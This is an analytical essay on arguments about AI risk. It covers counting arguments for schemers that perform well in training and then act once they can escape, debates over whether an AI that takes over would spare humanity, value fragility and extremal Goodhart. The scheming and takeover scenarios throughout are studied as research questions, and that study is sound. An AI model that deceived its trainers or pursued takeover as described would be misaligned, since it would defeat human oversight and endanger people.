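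Belrose and Pope apply the counting argument to a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network was trained on 992 examples. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and hardly any of these functions add correctly. They found that standard high-precision software could not compute the share that would get over half of the other sums right. A rough calculation with logarithms puts that share at about one in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this task do generalize to sums that were not in their training data.

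Larger networks usually do better than smaller ones, though the parody also implies that they should do worse, because they can represent more bad functions. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) that learns to recognize handwritten digits from 50,000 images. Fitting those images leaves roughly 450,000 degrees of freedom, yet the network does well on new images, and adding parameters typically improves it further.

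The bad networks do exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on examples outside the training set. In one experiment, the researchers found many such networks close to the path that ordinary training took. Each was nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training bypassed them all and ended at a network that scored 98.5% on the new examples.

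Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference itself. It works for dice because people make them to land equally often on each face. It would fail even for dice if we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. If we applied it to only two possibilities, that something happens or that it doesn't, it would give everything a 50% chance. MIRI's comparison with a lottery ticket relies on the same absurdity, since a ticket either wins or loses but doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. A ticket's true odds depend on how the lottery draws its numbers, and Belrose and Pope think forecasts about AI need a similar account of training.

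One could try to save the argument by applying the principle of indifference only to goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests restricting the principle to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If an AI stored its goal in a separate slot that determined all its behaviour, we might spread our expectations evenly over goals but not over behaviours. The parody would then fail, because it concerns behaviours, but the scheming argument would survive. Belrose and Pope reply that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because machinery that could serve any goal is less efficient than machinery specialized for the task. On their view, an AI's goal is mostly a convenient description of what it does.

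Their example is a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, the system would find one that exploits flaws in the second program's scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It would have no particular reason to choose blackmail or hacking. This system would serve patients badly, so the example shows that a bad proxy can do harm without any scheming.

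Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody can't support that figure, because showing that an argument fails removes a reason to believe its conclusion without giving a reason to believe the opposite. Belrose and Pope do briefly offer some direct evidence. Networks tend to favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that long chains of reasoning are hard to implement in networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. The 0.1% figure depends on how strong these tendencies are in future systems.

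### Proteins, programs and minds

*Counting Arguments and AI* (Gyges, 2026) compares the reasoning to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein's building blocks, observe that hardly any of them work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one that does. Some put the odds against particular products of evolution at 10^77 or 10^150 to one. These calculations assume a single blind draw and leave out natural selection, the mistake Yudkowsky described in *Optimization*. Working proteins also often resemble one another. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. If a series of small improvements leads to something that works, the size of the space doesn't matter.

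Gyges makes a similar point about the "no free lunch" theorems in computer science, which state that any two optimization methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. The theorems are correct, but optimization works in practice because the problems people want to solve are not an even sample of all problems. The result no longer holds if the average gives simpler problems more weight, as Arbital's simplicity prior does for goals.

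According to Gyges, counting possibilities is the core of MIRI's case. Gyges cites a passage in which Yudkowsky considers a space of minds described by a million bits. Any claim that no mind in that space has a certain property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be false. This supports only the claim that dangerous minds are possible. But Yudkowsky also wrote in 2013 that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. Gyges objects that nobody draws minds at random. Developers start from existing systems and data that people produced, and they can study each system before building the next.

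Yudkowsky agrees about the biology, but the comparison with his argument has a weakness. Creationists count possible proteins to argue that working ones could not have evolved, but natural selection explains why proteins work. Training similarly explains why AI systems earn high scores, but Yudkowsky and Soares already expect AI systems to work extremely well in pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. To answer them, Gyges has to show that concern for people tends to come with whatever training rewards.

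A trait can be rare among all possibilities and still be common among the outcomes that actually arise. Perhaps only a tiny share of the genomes that could build an animal as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, yet legs are common among clever animals because they are useful on land. Gyges argues that human concerns enter AI systems in a similar way, through the data and tasks that developers choose. Gyges rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, but accepts that a system trained only on something like pure mathematics would probably acquire few human values, and that careless developers could cause a disaster.

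An older quip makes the same objection about software. Almost every possible computer program crashes, so by this reasoning all the programs people use should crash too. They mostly don't, because programmers write them for a purpose and fix the faults they find. The usual reply, which doesn't depend on how many programs crash, is that new programs often do crash at first, and that programmers may not get a second try with an AI that attempts to take over the first time it runs. Critics answer, also without relying on that count, that the first AI systems that work at all will be too weak to take over, which leaves time for repairs.

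### What to expect before the evidence arrives

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that people with little other evidence still need a starting expectation, and that indifference often supplies a sensible one. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, it seems reasonable to give a particular resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to behave like a die. Anyone who rejects indifference altogether has to explain why this answer seems right.

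Carlsmith had already used restaurants to show the difficulty with such cases. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is. Without knowing Bob's tastes, we can't say which assumption is right. Carlsmith would still give Chinese food a substantial probability, and thinks it would be strange to be confident that Bob ate something else.

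Now suppose we learn that Bob recently went golfing, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting the options would have misled us about his leisure, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the restaurant very much. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it was reasonable to fear memorization before anyone had seen how large networks behave. That fear turned out to be wrong, but this doesn't show that training also avoids schemers. To show that, critics would have to identify what training selects for and explain why schemers lack it. Simplicity is a leading candidate, and some people think schemers could have simpler goals. Carlsmith agrees that with good evidence about what training selects for, it would matter much less whether the principle of indifference is sound.

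This defence supports only a moderate conclusion. Suppose someone is 90% confident that training picks a goal at random from a space where every goal is equally likely and one in 2^100 is friendly, and 10% confident that training produces a friendly goal half the time. Their overall chance of a friendly AI is 5%, nearly all of it from the second view. If only one goal in 2^1,000,000 were friendly, the chance would still be 5%. However large the space is, doubt about whether the count is relevant limits how certain of disaster it can make someone.

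Some defenders of counting reason this way. One, using invented figures, gives a superintelligent neural network with random parameters one chance in 10^9,999 of being friendly. This defender raises the estimate to about 20% after training on human text, because nobody knows how much that training shifts the odds, and to perhaps 50% after further training. Counting possibilities largely determines the first estimate but hardly affects the last.

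### Counting settings instead of functions

Other defenders think the parody counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many settings of the parameters can compute the same function. Functions with simple descriptions generally have more such settings, because they leave more of the parameters free to take any value.

Suppose a toy computer has 100 bits of memory. The rule for addition takes up 20 bits, and the other 80 can hold anything without affecting the answers. Memorizing the training examples takes up 60 bits, and the other 40 determine the answers to new sums, so each setting of those 40 gives a different function.

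| What the program does | Functions | Settings for each function | Total settings |
|--|--|--|--|
| Applies the rule | 1 | 2^80 | 2^80 |
| Memorizes the examples | 2^40 | 1 | 2^40 |

Memorizing functions outnumber the rule by about a trillion to one, but about a trillion times as many parameter settings produce the rule as produce the memorizers. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalize, so the parody doesn't refute an argument that counts settings.

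In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies this to goals. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", so a program that leaves its goal unspecified has more free bits, and whatever happens to be in memory fills the gap. If the gap is 20 bits long and only one filling means helpfulness, about a million others give the AI a different goal. Byrnes adds that a capable enough AI would behave well in training whichever of these goals it had, because scheming would serve almost any of them. Training would then not favor the helpful goal.

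Critics object that a schemer also needs parts that an honest AI could do without. It has to work out that good performance in training will serve its distant goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act. Each part fixes some bits that would otherwise be free. If pointing an AI at the intended goal takes g bits, and scheming takes c bits of extra machinery, then

number of schemers / number of honest AIs = 2^(g − c)

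Schemers outnumber honest AIs only if specifying the intended goal takes more bits (g) than the extra machinery for scheming (c). *Scheming AIs* gives a rough estimate of g. An AI that understands the world already has the concept of the intended goal, so training only has to pick out that concept. If the AI has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to do this. With g at 50, schemers would outnumber honest AIs by about a million billion to one if their extra machinery took no bits. If it took 60 bits, honest AIs would outnumber schemers by about a thousand to one.

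Nobody has measured c. Byrnes argues that any AI powerful enough to be dangerous will already be good at planning and deception, so scheming might need little extra machinery. He agrees that counting would provide negligible evidence if there were other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming. A real network also has no labelled goal slot or neatly separated free bits. Even people who favour counting settings concede that researchers don't yet understand parameter space well enough to do it.

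Another participant in the discussion asks what counting contributes once the possibilities have different weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%. The reply is that we can still add up the weighted possibilities, and that misaligned goals get most of the weight under every reasonable weighting. That may be true, but a defender would have to show it for each weighting and could no longer rely on the number of misaligned goals.

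Defenders also try to shift the burden of proof. They argue that a friendly AI is likely only if the probabilities reflect a great deal of specific information about human values, so anyone who expects training to provide this should explain how. Critics respond that nobody can derive the success of image recognition or speech synthesis from a theory of training either, yet both work. They add that AI systems learn such information from enormous amounts of human writing. But an AI could use that information to predict people without adopting their values. Researchers can test whether it adopts them by experimenting on trained models, but not by counting possible goals.

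### Arguments that need no count

The critics' objection applies to any argument that turns a share of possibilities into a probability without describing the process that chooses among them. It applies to the last step of the four-step argument, which treats the final state of the world as a random draw from the target. It also applies to Arbital's claim about randomly drawn goals and Bensinger's about randomly drawn plans, if they are meant as forecasts. Both weight the possibilities by length instead of equally, but they still need a reason to think AI training follows those weights.

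The paradoxes of indifference don't affect the arguments from scarce resources, because neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem nor Benson-Tilsen and Soares's assigns probabilities to goals or outcomes. Critics can still dispute, on other grounds, whether the real world fits these models.

Both results start from a premise about the optimizer's goal. If someone defends that premise by saying that most goals ignore people, the objection to counting possibilities applies again. If they defend it with an account of how training shapes goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares try to with their ice cream example, critics have to challenge that account. Sometimes the premise needs no defence. If a company deliberately built an AI whose only goal was to produce as many computer chips as possible, everyone would know that its goal left people out, however many other goals it might have had.

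## The case that human survival is cheap to keep

An AI that wanted only computer chips would give people no weight, but some AI safety researchers think even a little weight would probably save them. A civilization able to use the whole Solar System and the galaxies beyond it would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth habitable. On this view, the independence assumption fails if the AI's goal gives humans any weight.

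### What sparing humanity would cost

In the exchange under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, mostly by saving time. An AI that built up industry as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect, so keeping Earth livable would slow it down. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, or only hours or days if such an AI developed as fast as MIRI expected.

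Waiting a month loses little when the resources will last for billions of years. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of waiting puts one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of range. Waiting a month would then lose about one part in 60 billion, and waiting a day about one part in 1.8 trillion.

Stopping people from building a rival AI might also take few resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the exchange, told Soares that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with what people's bodies use.

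Christiano argues that if keeping humans alive takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against them will matter more than the value of their atoms. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and he thinks they would also spend far more to help aliens or to respect gods they doubt exist.

Christiano nevertheless put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He was most worried about war between AI systems, because a few days' head start could decide which AI gets the resources, even though it adds almost nothing to the total. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no safer way to win, and some AI might want Earth in particular or simply dislike humans. He considered each of these more likely than an AI killing people out of pure indifference. Another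 participant first put the chance that a takeover would kill literally everyone at about one in three, and later lowered it.

### A small cost and no reason to pay it

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts that sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of the Sun's energy. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and an AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would have to give up that share to leave a gap for Earth. The same share of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

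We can write the choice as a comparison. Let everything the AI could achieve with all its resources be worth 1 to it, and suppose each unit of resources is worth the same. If sparing humans costs a share c of the resources, and their survival is worth w to the AI on the same scale, then it spares them when

w > c

If c is one in ten billion, an AI with w at one in a billion spares humanity by a wide margin. An AI with w at zero would not spare humanity even if c were a billion times smaller. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem contains the same comparison for regions their agent cares slightly about.

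Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the Solar System has almost no bearing on whether an AI would keep humans alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive. An AI that wanted people to live could get that much from a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

| What the AI leaves for humans | What it has in total | Share given up |
|--|--|--|
| Power for human bodies | The sunlight that reaches Earth | About 1 in 220,000 |
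| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | The Sun's whole output | About 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Power for human bodies | The Sun's whole output | About 1 in 480 trillion |

The table leaves out the much larger amount of energy needed to grow food, but it shows that human survival can depend on how much energy the AI has. If w is one in a million, people die under an AI that has only Earth's sunlight and live under one that has the whole Sun. If w is zero, they die however much energy it has. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether to expect w to be small but positive or zero.

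Arnault is an awkward example because, as readers noted in the comments on the essay, he has given roughly $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's analogy. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault spends money on his own goals. Even if he gave away his fortune at random in gifts of $77, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

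This last step reasons from the number of possibilities, so it assumes the AI chooses among them at random. One reader objects that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, not for an arbitrary favour. Another reader imagines a distant successor of today's models replying that every earlier model would want an Earth too, and that humans set little aside for the species they drove extinct.

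An AI that placed no value on people might still have a practical reason to keep them. Yudkowsky compares humans trading with an AI for sunlight to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77, which works only if he can't get one for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage doesn't show that the AI would keep people, because the textbook calculation assumes both parties go on existing whether or not they trade.

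Christiano suggests a less ordinary kind of trade, in which a civilization that kept control of its AIs could run simulations where an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward the AIs that treat their makers kindly. An AI that saw a one-in-a-billion chance of being in such a test, with everything it owned at stake, would gain by giving up one ten-billionth of its resources to spare humans. Others suggest that sparing humans would take few resources and would show any alien AIs that this one doesn't betray those who helped it.

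These reasons can make w positive even for an AI that has no kindness, but they depend on guesses about beings nobody has observed. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record the contents of human brains and sell them to aliens, which would take fewer resources than preserving Earth. He counts that as death, since the people's bodies would be gone.

### Surviving in a disappointing future

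If an AI left humanity the Sun and took every other star, people would survive, perhaps comfortably, with one of the more than a hundred billion stars in our galaxy. Someone who hoped that human descendants would fill the universe with worthwhile lives would have lost nearly everything, but the four-step argument would still be wrong to conclude that almost certainly nobody is left alive.

Shulman pressed Soares on this distinction. He said most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so people should warn of near-certain death only if they believe in it on good evidence. Soares replied that he mainly wanted to make the future of the universe wonderful, and that he thought most people would find on reflection that they cared about more than their own pleasant lives. He also thought it unlikely that humanity would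 survive confined to the Solar System.

Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) directly questions the claim that human value is complex and fragile. The usual examples of disaster involve a person writing down what matters and forgetting something crucial, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and leaving out the nostrils. Software that learns from many examples also makes errors, but its output usually looks very much like a face. Grace expects values learned this way to be wrong in similarly minor ways. Even a written description might come fairly close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

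The examples also assume that one AI quickly takes over the world and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify or replace them, and the outcome depends on whether correction keeps pace with that influence. Grace points out that companies and political competition already pull the world away from what people broadly want, while laws and social pressure pull it back. AI might even help with that correction. If AI does eventually lock in slightly wrong values, Grace suspects the result could still be a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one imaginable.

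Grace presents these as open empirical questions. Her reasoning bears on survival only indirectly, because everyone can be alive in a future that falls far short of utopia. But even a slight error could be fatal if it concerned what counts as a living person.

### Small differences at the extremes

One weakness in Grace's comparison with faces is that using software to generate a typical face is different from searching all possible images for the one it rates most facelike. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get high-frequency noise.

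Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim for it. Extremal Goodhart is the version that concerns extreme values. A proxy may track true utility well among familiar outcomes but can stop tracking it in the far larger space that a strong optimizer searches. Carlsmith explains that a near-perfect proxy score then gives no information about true utility, so we should expect the result to be about as good as a random outcome. If nearly all random outcomes lack people, this restores the independence assumption even for a proxy that works well in ordinary life.

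He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. Beyond that stretch, the lines separate and end up far apart. Similarly, stealing from the poor is wrong under almost all moral theories, but the theories differ greatly on what someone who could rearrange the universe should do.

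Carlsmith says that the argument is not airtight, because someone has to explain when and why the connection between the proxy and true utility breaks down. For example, suppose the proxy equals true utility plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width across outcomes. If we pick the outcome with the highest proxy score from 1,000 random ones, its true utility is, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above that of a typical outcome. If we pick from a trillion, it is about 5 standard deviations above. In this case, more optimization keeps improving the result even though half of the variation in the proxy is noise.

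Now suppose that one outcome in a billion also has a glitch that adds a random bonus of a thousand to a million standard deviations to its proxy score. A search through 1,000 outcomes will almost certainly miss these glitches, so its result is as good as before. A search through a trillion will find about a thousand of them and choose the one with the biggest bonus, whose true utility is on average no higher than a typical outcome's. Extremal Goodhart therefore requires errors that are rare and very large, like the spikes in the proxies that Cross and colleagues constructed.

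Optimizing a flawed proxy doesn't necessarily kill people. If the proxy gives its lowest score to every outcome without living people, even the strongest optimizer will keep some alive, though it may do something awful to them. For instance, an AI that maximized the happiness reported by living humans might drug or threaten them, but it would need them alive to report being happy.

Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly, each should expect a world intensely optimized for the other's values to be worth little by its own. Nothing in the argument restricts it to machines, so he applies it to humans too. Some of his friends would happily replay one blissful experience forever, which Yudkowsky regards as the loss of nearly all value. If small differences in values always lead to such losses, most people should fear each other's ideal worlds. Someone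 who finds that hard to accept has a reason to doubt the argument about AI as well, unless human values differ much more from an AI's than from each other.

The smaller the gap between an AI's values and human values, the more optimization it takes for them to favor different outcomes. A paperclip maker and a human diverge under even mild optimization, because neither values what the other wants. But an AI that tries to be helpful and honest, with slightly odd ideas of what those words mean, would behave almost exactly as people hoped in everyday work. Its behavior would diverge from what they hoped only under very strong optimization. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how strong that optimization would have to be.

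How much an AI values additional resources also affects how much is at stake. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of matter and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. It would then gain comparatively little from seizing the world. The comparison with w changes too, because losing one part in ten billion of its resources would reduce its utility by far less than one part in ten billion.

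### When several agents share power

Carlsmith doubts that dividing power among many AI systems protects value if none of them shares a given person's values, though people often feel safer about such a future than one in which a single system rules. The systems might bargain until they act as a single agent with combined goals, which brings back the original problem. Or they might divide the universe, with one making paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, and someone who cares about none of these would be no better off. He considers whether rivals would keep one another from extremes, but he hasn't found a convincing account of how that would make the future better for someone whose values none of them share.

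Power-sharing looks more useful for survival, since only one of the agents has to care about people. Suppose fifty AI systems had similar power, and each had an independent 5% chance of valuing people enough to spend resources keeping them alive. The chance that at least one did would be about 92%. That chance would be much lower if developers trained all fifty by similar methods, because the systems would tend to have the same flaws. The one that cared would also have to keep the other forty-nine away from Earth, or offer them something in exchange for leaving it alone.

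Rivalry between AIs could also make people harder to save, since Christiano's main reason to expect mass death was war between AIs. Even without war, AIs might agree on how to split the Solar System and leave humans out of the negotiations. A commenter on Soares's essay points out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly while taking other people's land.

Value fragility can make conflict more likely because it applies to AIs' values as well as human ones. An AI that expected humans to optimize the universe for human values might consider that future nearly worthless, and so attempt a takeover even with poor odds of success. Carlsmith suggests that people could reduce this incentive by credibly committing to share power. If an AI's wants took few resources to satisfy, humans could satisfy most of them while giving up little.

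### What a slight preference would preserve

The comparison between w and c determines whether an AI sets resources aside for something to do with humans, but not what it would spend them on. This is Soares's main reply to Christiano in an exchange reproduced in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* (2024).

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring, at least a little, about whether weak beings that already exist get what they want. He argues that people care about actual cows in this way and would not be satisfied with improved cow-shaped objects. He thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to weak beings. Humans are the only advanced minds anyone has observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth.

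Soares doubts that people are kind in this sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into beings that understood friendship. He expects that humans who met an immature alien species would teach it human ideals before granting its wishes. The danger to the fish, or to us, is therefore that someone would prefer another use for the same small amount of resources. Similarly, people who preserved a wilderness might end the suffering of its animals and adjust it to their taste until little of the original remained.

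Even an AI that sincerely wanted to satisfy human preferences would have to decide which ones. If it granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would survive what they asked for. It could also go by what people say, what they do, or what they would want after long reflection. A baby's present wishes, for example, don't settle whether it should grow up. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on so many details that a very different mind would probably fill them in differently and end up with something people would not recognize as kindness.

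Christiano accepts that many contingent facts made people kind, but draws the opposite lesson. If ten separate influences each pushed humans towards kindness, other minds probably have some of them too, or others like them, and the total should vary less than if everything depended on one lucky accident. He also thinks messy preferences make some kindness more likely. Suppose an AI had a million unrelated preferences of equal weight, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being kind. At least one would almost certainly be kind, and its weight of one in a million would be a thousand times the largest share of resources that Christiano estimates human survival would require.

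Yudkowsky draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same messiness. He expects that an AI with a hundred haphazard desires would have at least one that more energy could always satisfy a little better, and that this would be enough to make it want all of the Sun's energy. Both views could be right about the same AI, since the insatiable desire would give it a use for Earth's sunlight, but a strong enough desire to be kind could still lead it to leave that sunlight alone.

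A preference for humans might also be a rule about how to treat them. One commenter under Soares's essay suggests that AIs trained on human culture could learn to respect other beings' boundaries. Such a rule would give an AI no reason to create humans, but it would prohibit replacing existing ones with improved copies, which is the outcome Soares fears. The rule would protect people as long as the AI kept it as it grew more powerful.

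Some forms of concern for humans might be worse than none. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay describe an AI that cares intensely about a distorted idea of people and locks them in permanent pleasure, or fills the world with chips that imitate one part of a brain. One reader objects that people who offer the reassurance that AI might care a little rarely mention outcomes worse than death.

Soares grants that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to their preferences in precisely the right way. He doubts that the AI would do this in the right way, though he is unsure whether his confidence exceeds 90%. He reasons that few of the possible ways leave people alive and recognizable, so the objection to counting possibilities applies here too.

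## Which measure over outcomes is the right one

Soares's doubt that a slight preference would save anyone and the four-step argument both depend on how much weight each possibility gets. The uniform measure puts the chance of human survival in the sixty-switch world at about one in a million. Other measures on the same switches give probabilities from nearly zero to nearly one. Each measure amounts to a guess about the process that produces the outcome, so it is useful for forecasting only if the real process resembles that guess.

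### Physical volume

The obvious way to measure sets of physical states comes from statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of particles. A state lists the position and momentum of every particle, and the size of a set of states is its volume in the space of all such lists. Physicists have good reasons to use volume. Under the laws of mechanics, each region of states in an isolated system evolves into another region of the same volume. Many systems left alone for long enough also spend time in each region roughly in proportion to its volume.

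Equilibrium states, in which matter is evenly mixed and has no structure, take up nearly all of the volume. If a box holds 100 gas molecules, the chance of finding them all in the left half is about one in 10^30. When 18 grams of ice melt, the volume of states available to the water grows by a factor of about 10^(7 × 10^23), a number with about 700 billion trillion digits. Living bodies are very far from equilibrium, so this measure puts step 2 of the argument, that humans are alive in only a tiny share of states, beyond reasonable doubt.

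But the same measure excludes factories and computers just as strongly. Suppose an AI's target is every state that contains a billion paperclips. A state drawn from that target in proportion to volume would have a billion paperclips in lukewarm, well-mixed matter, with no factory and no AI. If the draw were a good forecast of what happens to people, it would also be a good forecast for the AI's own hardware. Adding computers to the target would ensure that the drawn state contains them, but everything the target doesn't specify would still be structureless matter.

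That would be a fair prediction if the optimizer stopped constraining whatever it didn't care about and waited for it to reach equilibrium. But a forest doesn't reach equilibrium just because an AI is indifferent to it, since sunlight keeps supplying it with energy. The forest's future depends on whether the AI blocks the light, cuts down the trees or works somewhere else, and the volume of equilibrium states doesn't affect that choice.

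### Coarser categories

People don't care where each molecule is, so we could count broader categories instead. In the switch world, the number of survival switches in the right position ranges from 0 to 20. Giving those 21 counts equal weight gives humans a 1/21 chance of survival. If we sort the switches into four groups of five and give equal weight to each number of fully correct groups, from 0 to 4, the chance is 1/5. With only two categories, alive and dead, it is 1/2, which repeats the lottery-ticket mistake.

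The figure of 1/21 looks arbitrary, but it is exactly right in one situation. Suppose a single unknown cause acts on all twenty switches and leaves each one correct with probability p, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that all twenty are correct is then

∫₀¹ p²⁰ dp = 1/21

and every other count is equally likely too. The uniform measure treats the switches as twenty separate coin flips. The two answers differ by a factor of about 50,000 because conditions that share a cause tend to hold or fail together.

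Air, temperature and food on Earth share causes. An AI that left the biosphere alone would leave all three roughly as they are, and one that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would ruin all three. Twenty independent coin flips are therefore a poor model of the planet. But 1/21 isn't a good estimate either, because we have no particular reason to think every value of p is equally likely.

### Starting from the present

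The default distribution begins with the world as it is. Suppose all twenty survival switches start in the right positions and each has a one in a thousand chance of being disturbed. The chance that all twenty stay right is 0.999^20, or about 98%. If each switch has a one in ten chance of being disturbed, the chance that all twenty stay right falls to about 12%. It falls to the uniform distribution's one in a million if the disturbance is so thorough that each switch is as likely to end up wrong as right.

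A world that starts in good order can get there slowly. The table shows what happens if every switch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping each round and nobody puts any switch back.

| Rounds | Chance that all twenty switches are right at the end |
|--|--|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 83,000 |
| 5,000 | About 1 in a million |

So the uniform measure describes the distant future of a world that nobody maintains, and the default distribution describes its near future. The later rows overstate people's chances of survival, because humans who died in round 40 would not come back when the switches returned to the right settings. The chance that all twenty switches stay right through 1,000 rounds is about two in a billion. But people repair things, and a population that corrected each disturbance before it became fatal could last indefinitely.

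The default distribution is hard to pin down. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* remarks that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that explaining why with default probabilities already requires most of what a theory of optimization was supposed to explain. The default distribution also describes a world in which the optimizer does nothing, while survival depends most on the chance that each switch gets disturbed while the optimizer is at work. The arguments from scarce resources are reasons to think this chance is high for any switch that takes up matter or energy the optimizer could use. Christiano's estimates of how little it would take to spare people are reasons to think it could be low, but neither side derives its number from a measure over outcomes.

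### A narrow target that the optimizer rarely misses

Whether a target is "narrow" also depends on whether the default distribution takes the optimizer into account. In the switch world, the target takes up about one billionth of the outcome space, so reaching it counts as 30 bits of optimization power. But if somebody builds an optimizer that succeeds 99 times out of 100, the target has a probability of 99% for anyone who knows about the optimizer, and reaching it counts as about 0.01 bits.

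One reader in the same discussion objects to Yudkowsky's definition on these grounds, because someone who knew everything would never be surprised and so would find no optimizers anywhere. The reply is that optimization power measures how surprising the result would be to someone who assumed no optimizer was present. It measures the amount of optimization without having to define optimization, just as length measures how long an object is without having to define the object.

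That answer saves the definition but creates a problem for the four-step argument. The target is small under a distribution that leaves the optimizer out, but the conclusion is about a world with an optimizer in it. A thermostat makes a narrow band of temperatures almost certain, but we can't infer from the band's narrowness whether the windows are open. To find the chance of human survival, we need the distribution of outcomes *with* the optimizer running, including its effects on everything the target doesn't specify. If we had that distribution, we could calculate the chance from it directly, without using the target's size.

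Entropy, the usual way to quantify spread in information theory, doesn't remove the need to choose a measure over outcomes. For continuous quantities, it depends on the units. A length that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 metre has an entropy of 0 bits in metres and about 6.6 bits in centimetres. Comparing the distribution with a reference distribution removes this dependence, but someone still has to choose the reference, which amounts to choosing a measure.

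Another participant suggests measuring a state by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A molecule-by-molecule description of an ice cube takes a shorter program than one of the same amount of liquid water, and this seems to be a fact about the ice rather than about anyone's knowledge.

### Weighting by simplicity

A simplicity prior, which favours outcomes that shorter programs can produce, can break the independence assumption in the switch world. Suppose a 10-bit program sets all sixty switches up, and a 20-bit program sets the target's thirty switches up and the other thirty down. Both outcomes satisfy the optimizer's target, which only needs its own thirty switches up. Ignoring all other outcomes, the first is 1,024 times as likely as the second. Humans therefore survive with a probability of about 99.9% if they need their switches up, and about 0.1% if they need them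 down.

The target and human survival depend on separate switches here, but we can still infer a lot about one from the other, because a simple pattern tends to cover the whole world. That pattern may or may not favour people.

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, so Cross and colleagues could not use a simplicity prior to say how likely a proxy is to be catastrophic. A short proof from August 2026 shows that the probability that a proxy is catastrophic, given that it has passed the designers' test, can be made as close to 0 or 1 as one likes by choosing a suitable universal machine (an idealized computer that can run any program).

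One can build such a machine from any universal machine and any catastrophic proxy that passes the test. The new machine reads the first n bits of its program. If any of them is 1, it prints the catastrophic proxy and stops. If they are all 0, it runs the rest of the program on the old machine. The new machine is still universal, because every old program works on it after n zeros. But a random string of bits makes it print the catastrophic proxy with a probability of at least 1 − 2^-n, which is more than 99.9999% when n is 20. If the machine is built to print a harmless proxy instead, the probability of a catastrophe is at most 2^-n.

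Nobody would seriously choose a machine like that, but to rule it out we have to say which machine is the natural one. For a forecast about AI, that machine would have to reflect what is easy to learn with a given training process. Network designs might differ, for instance, in how compactly they represent wave-like curves. A learned goal might also be complex, because an AI trained on enormous amounts of data can absorb a great deal of detail from it.

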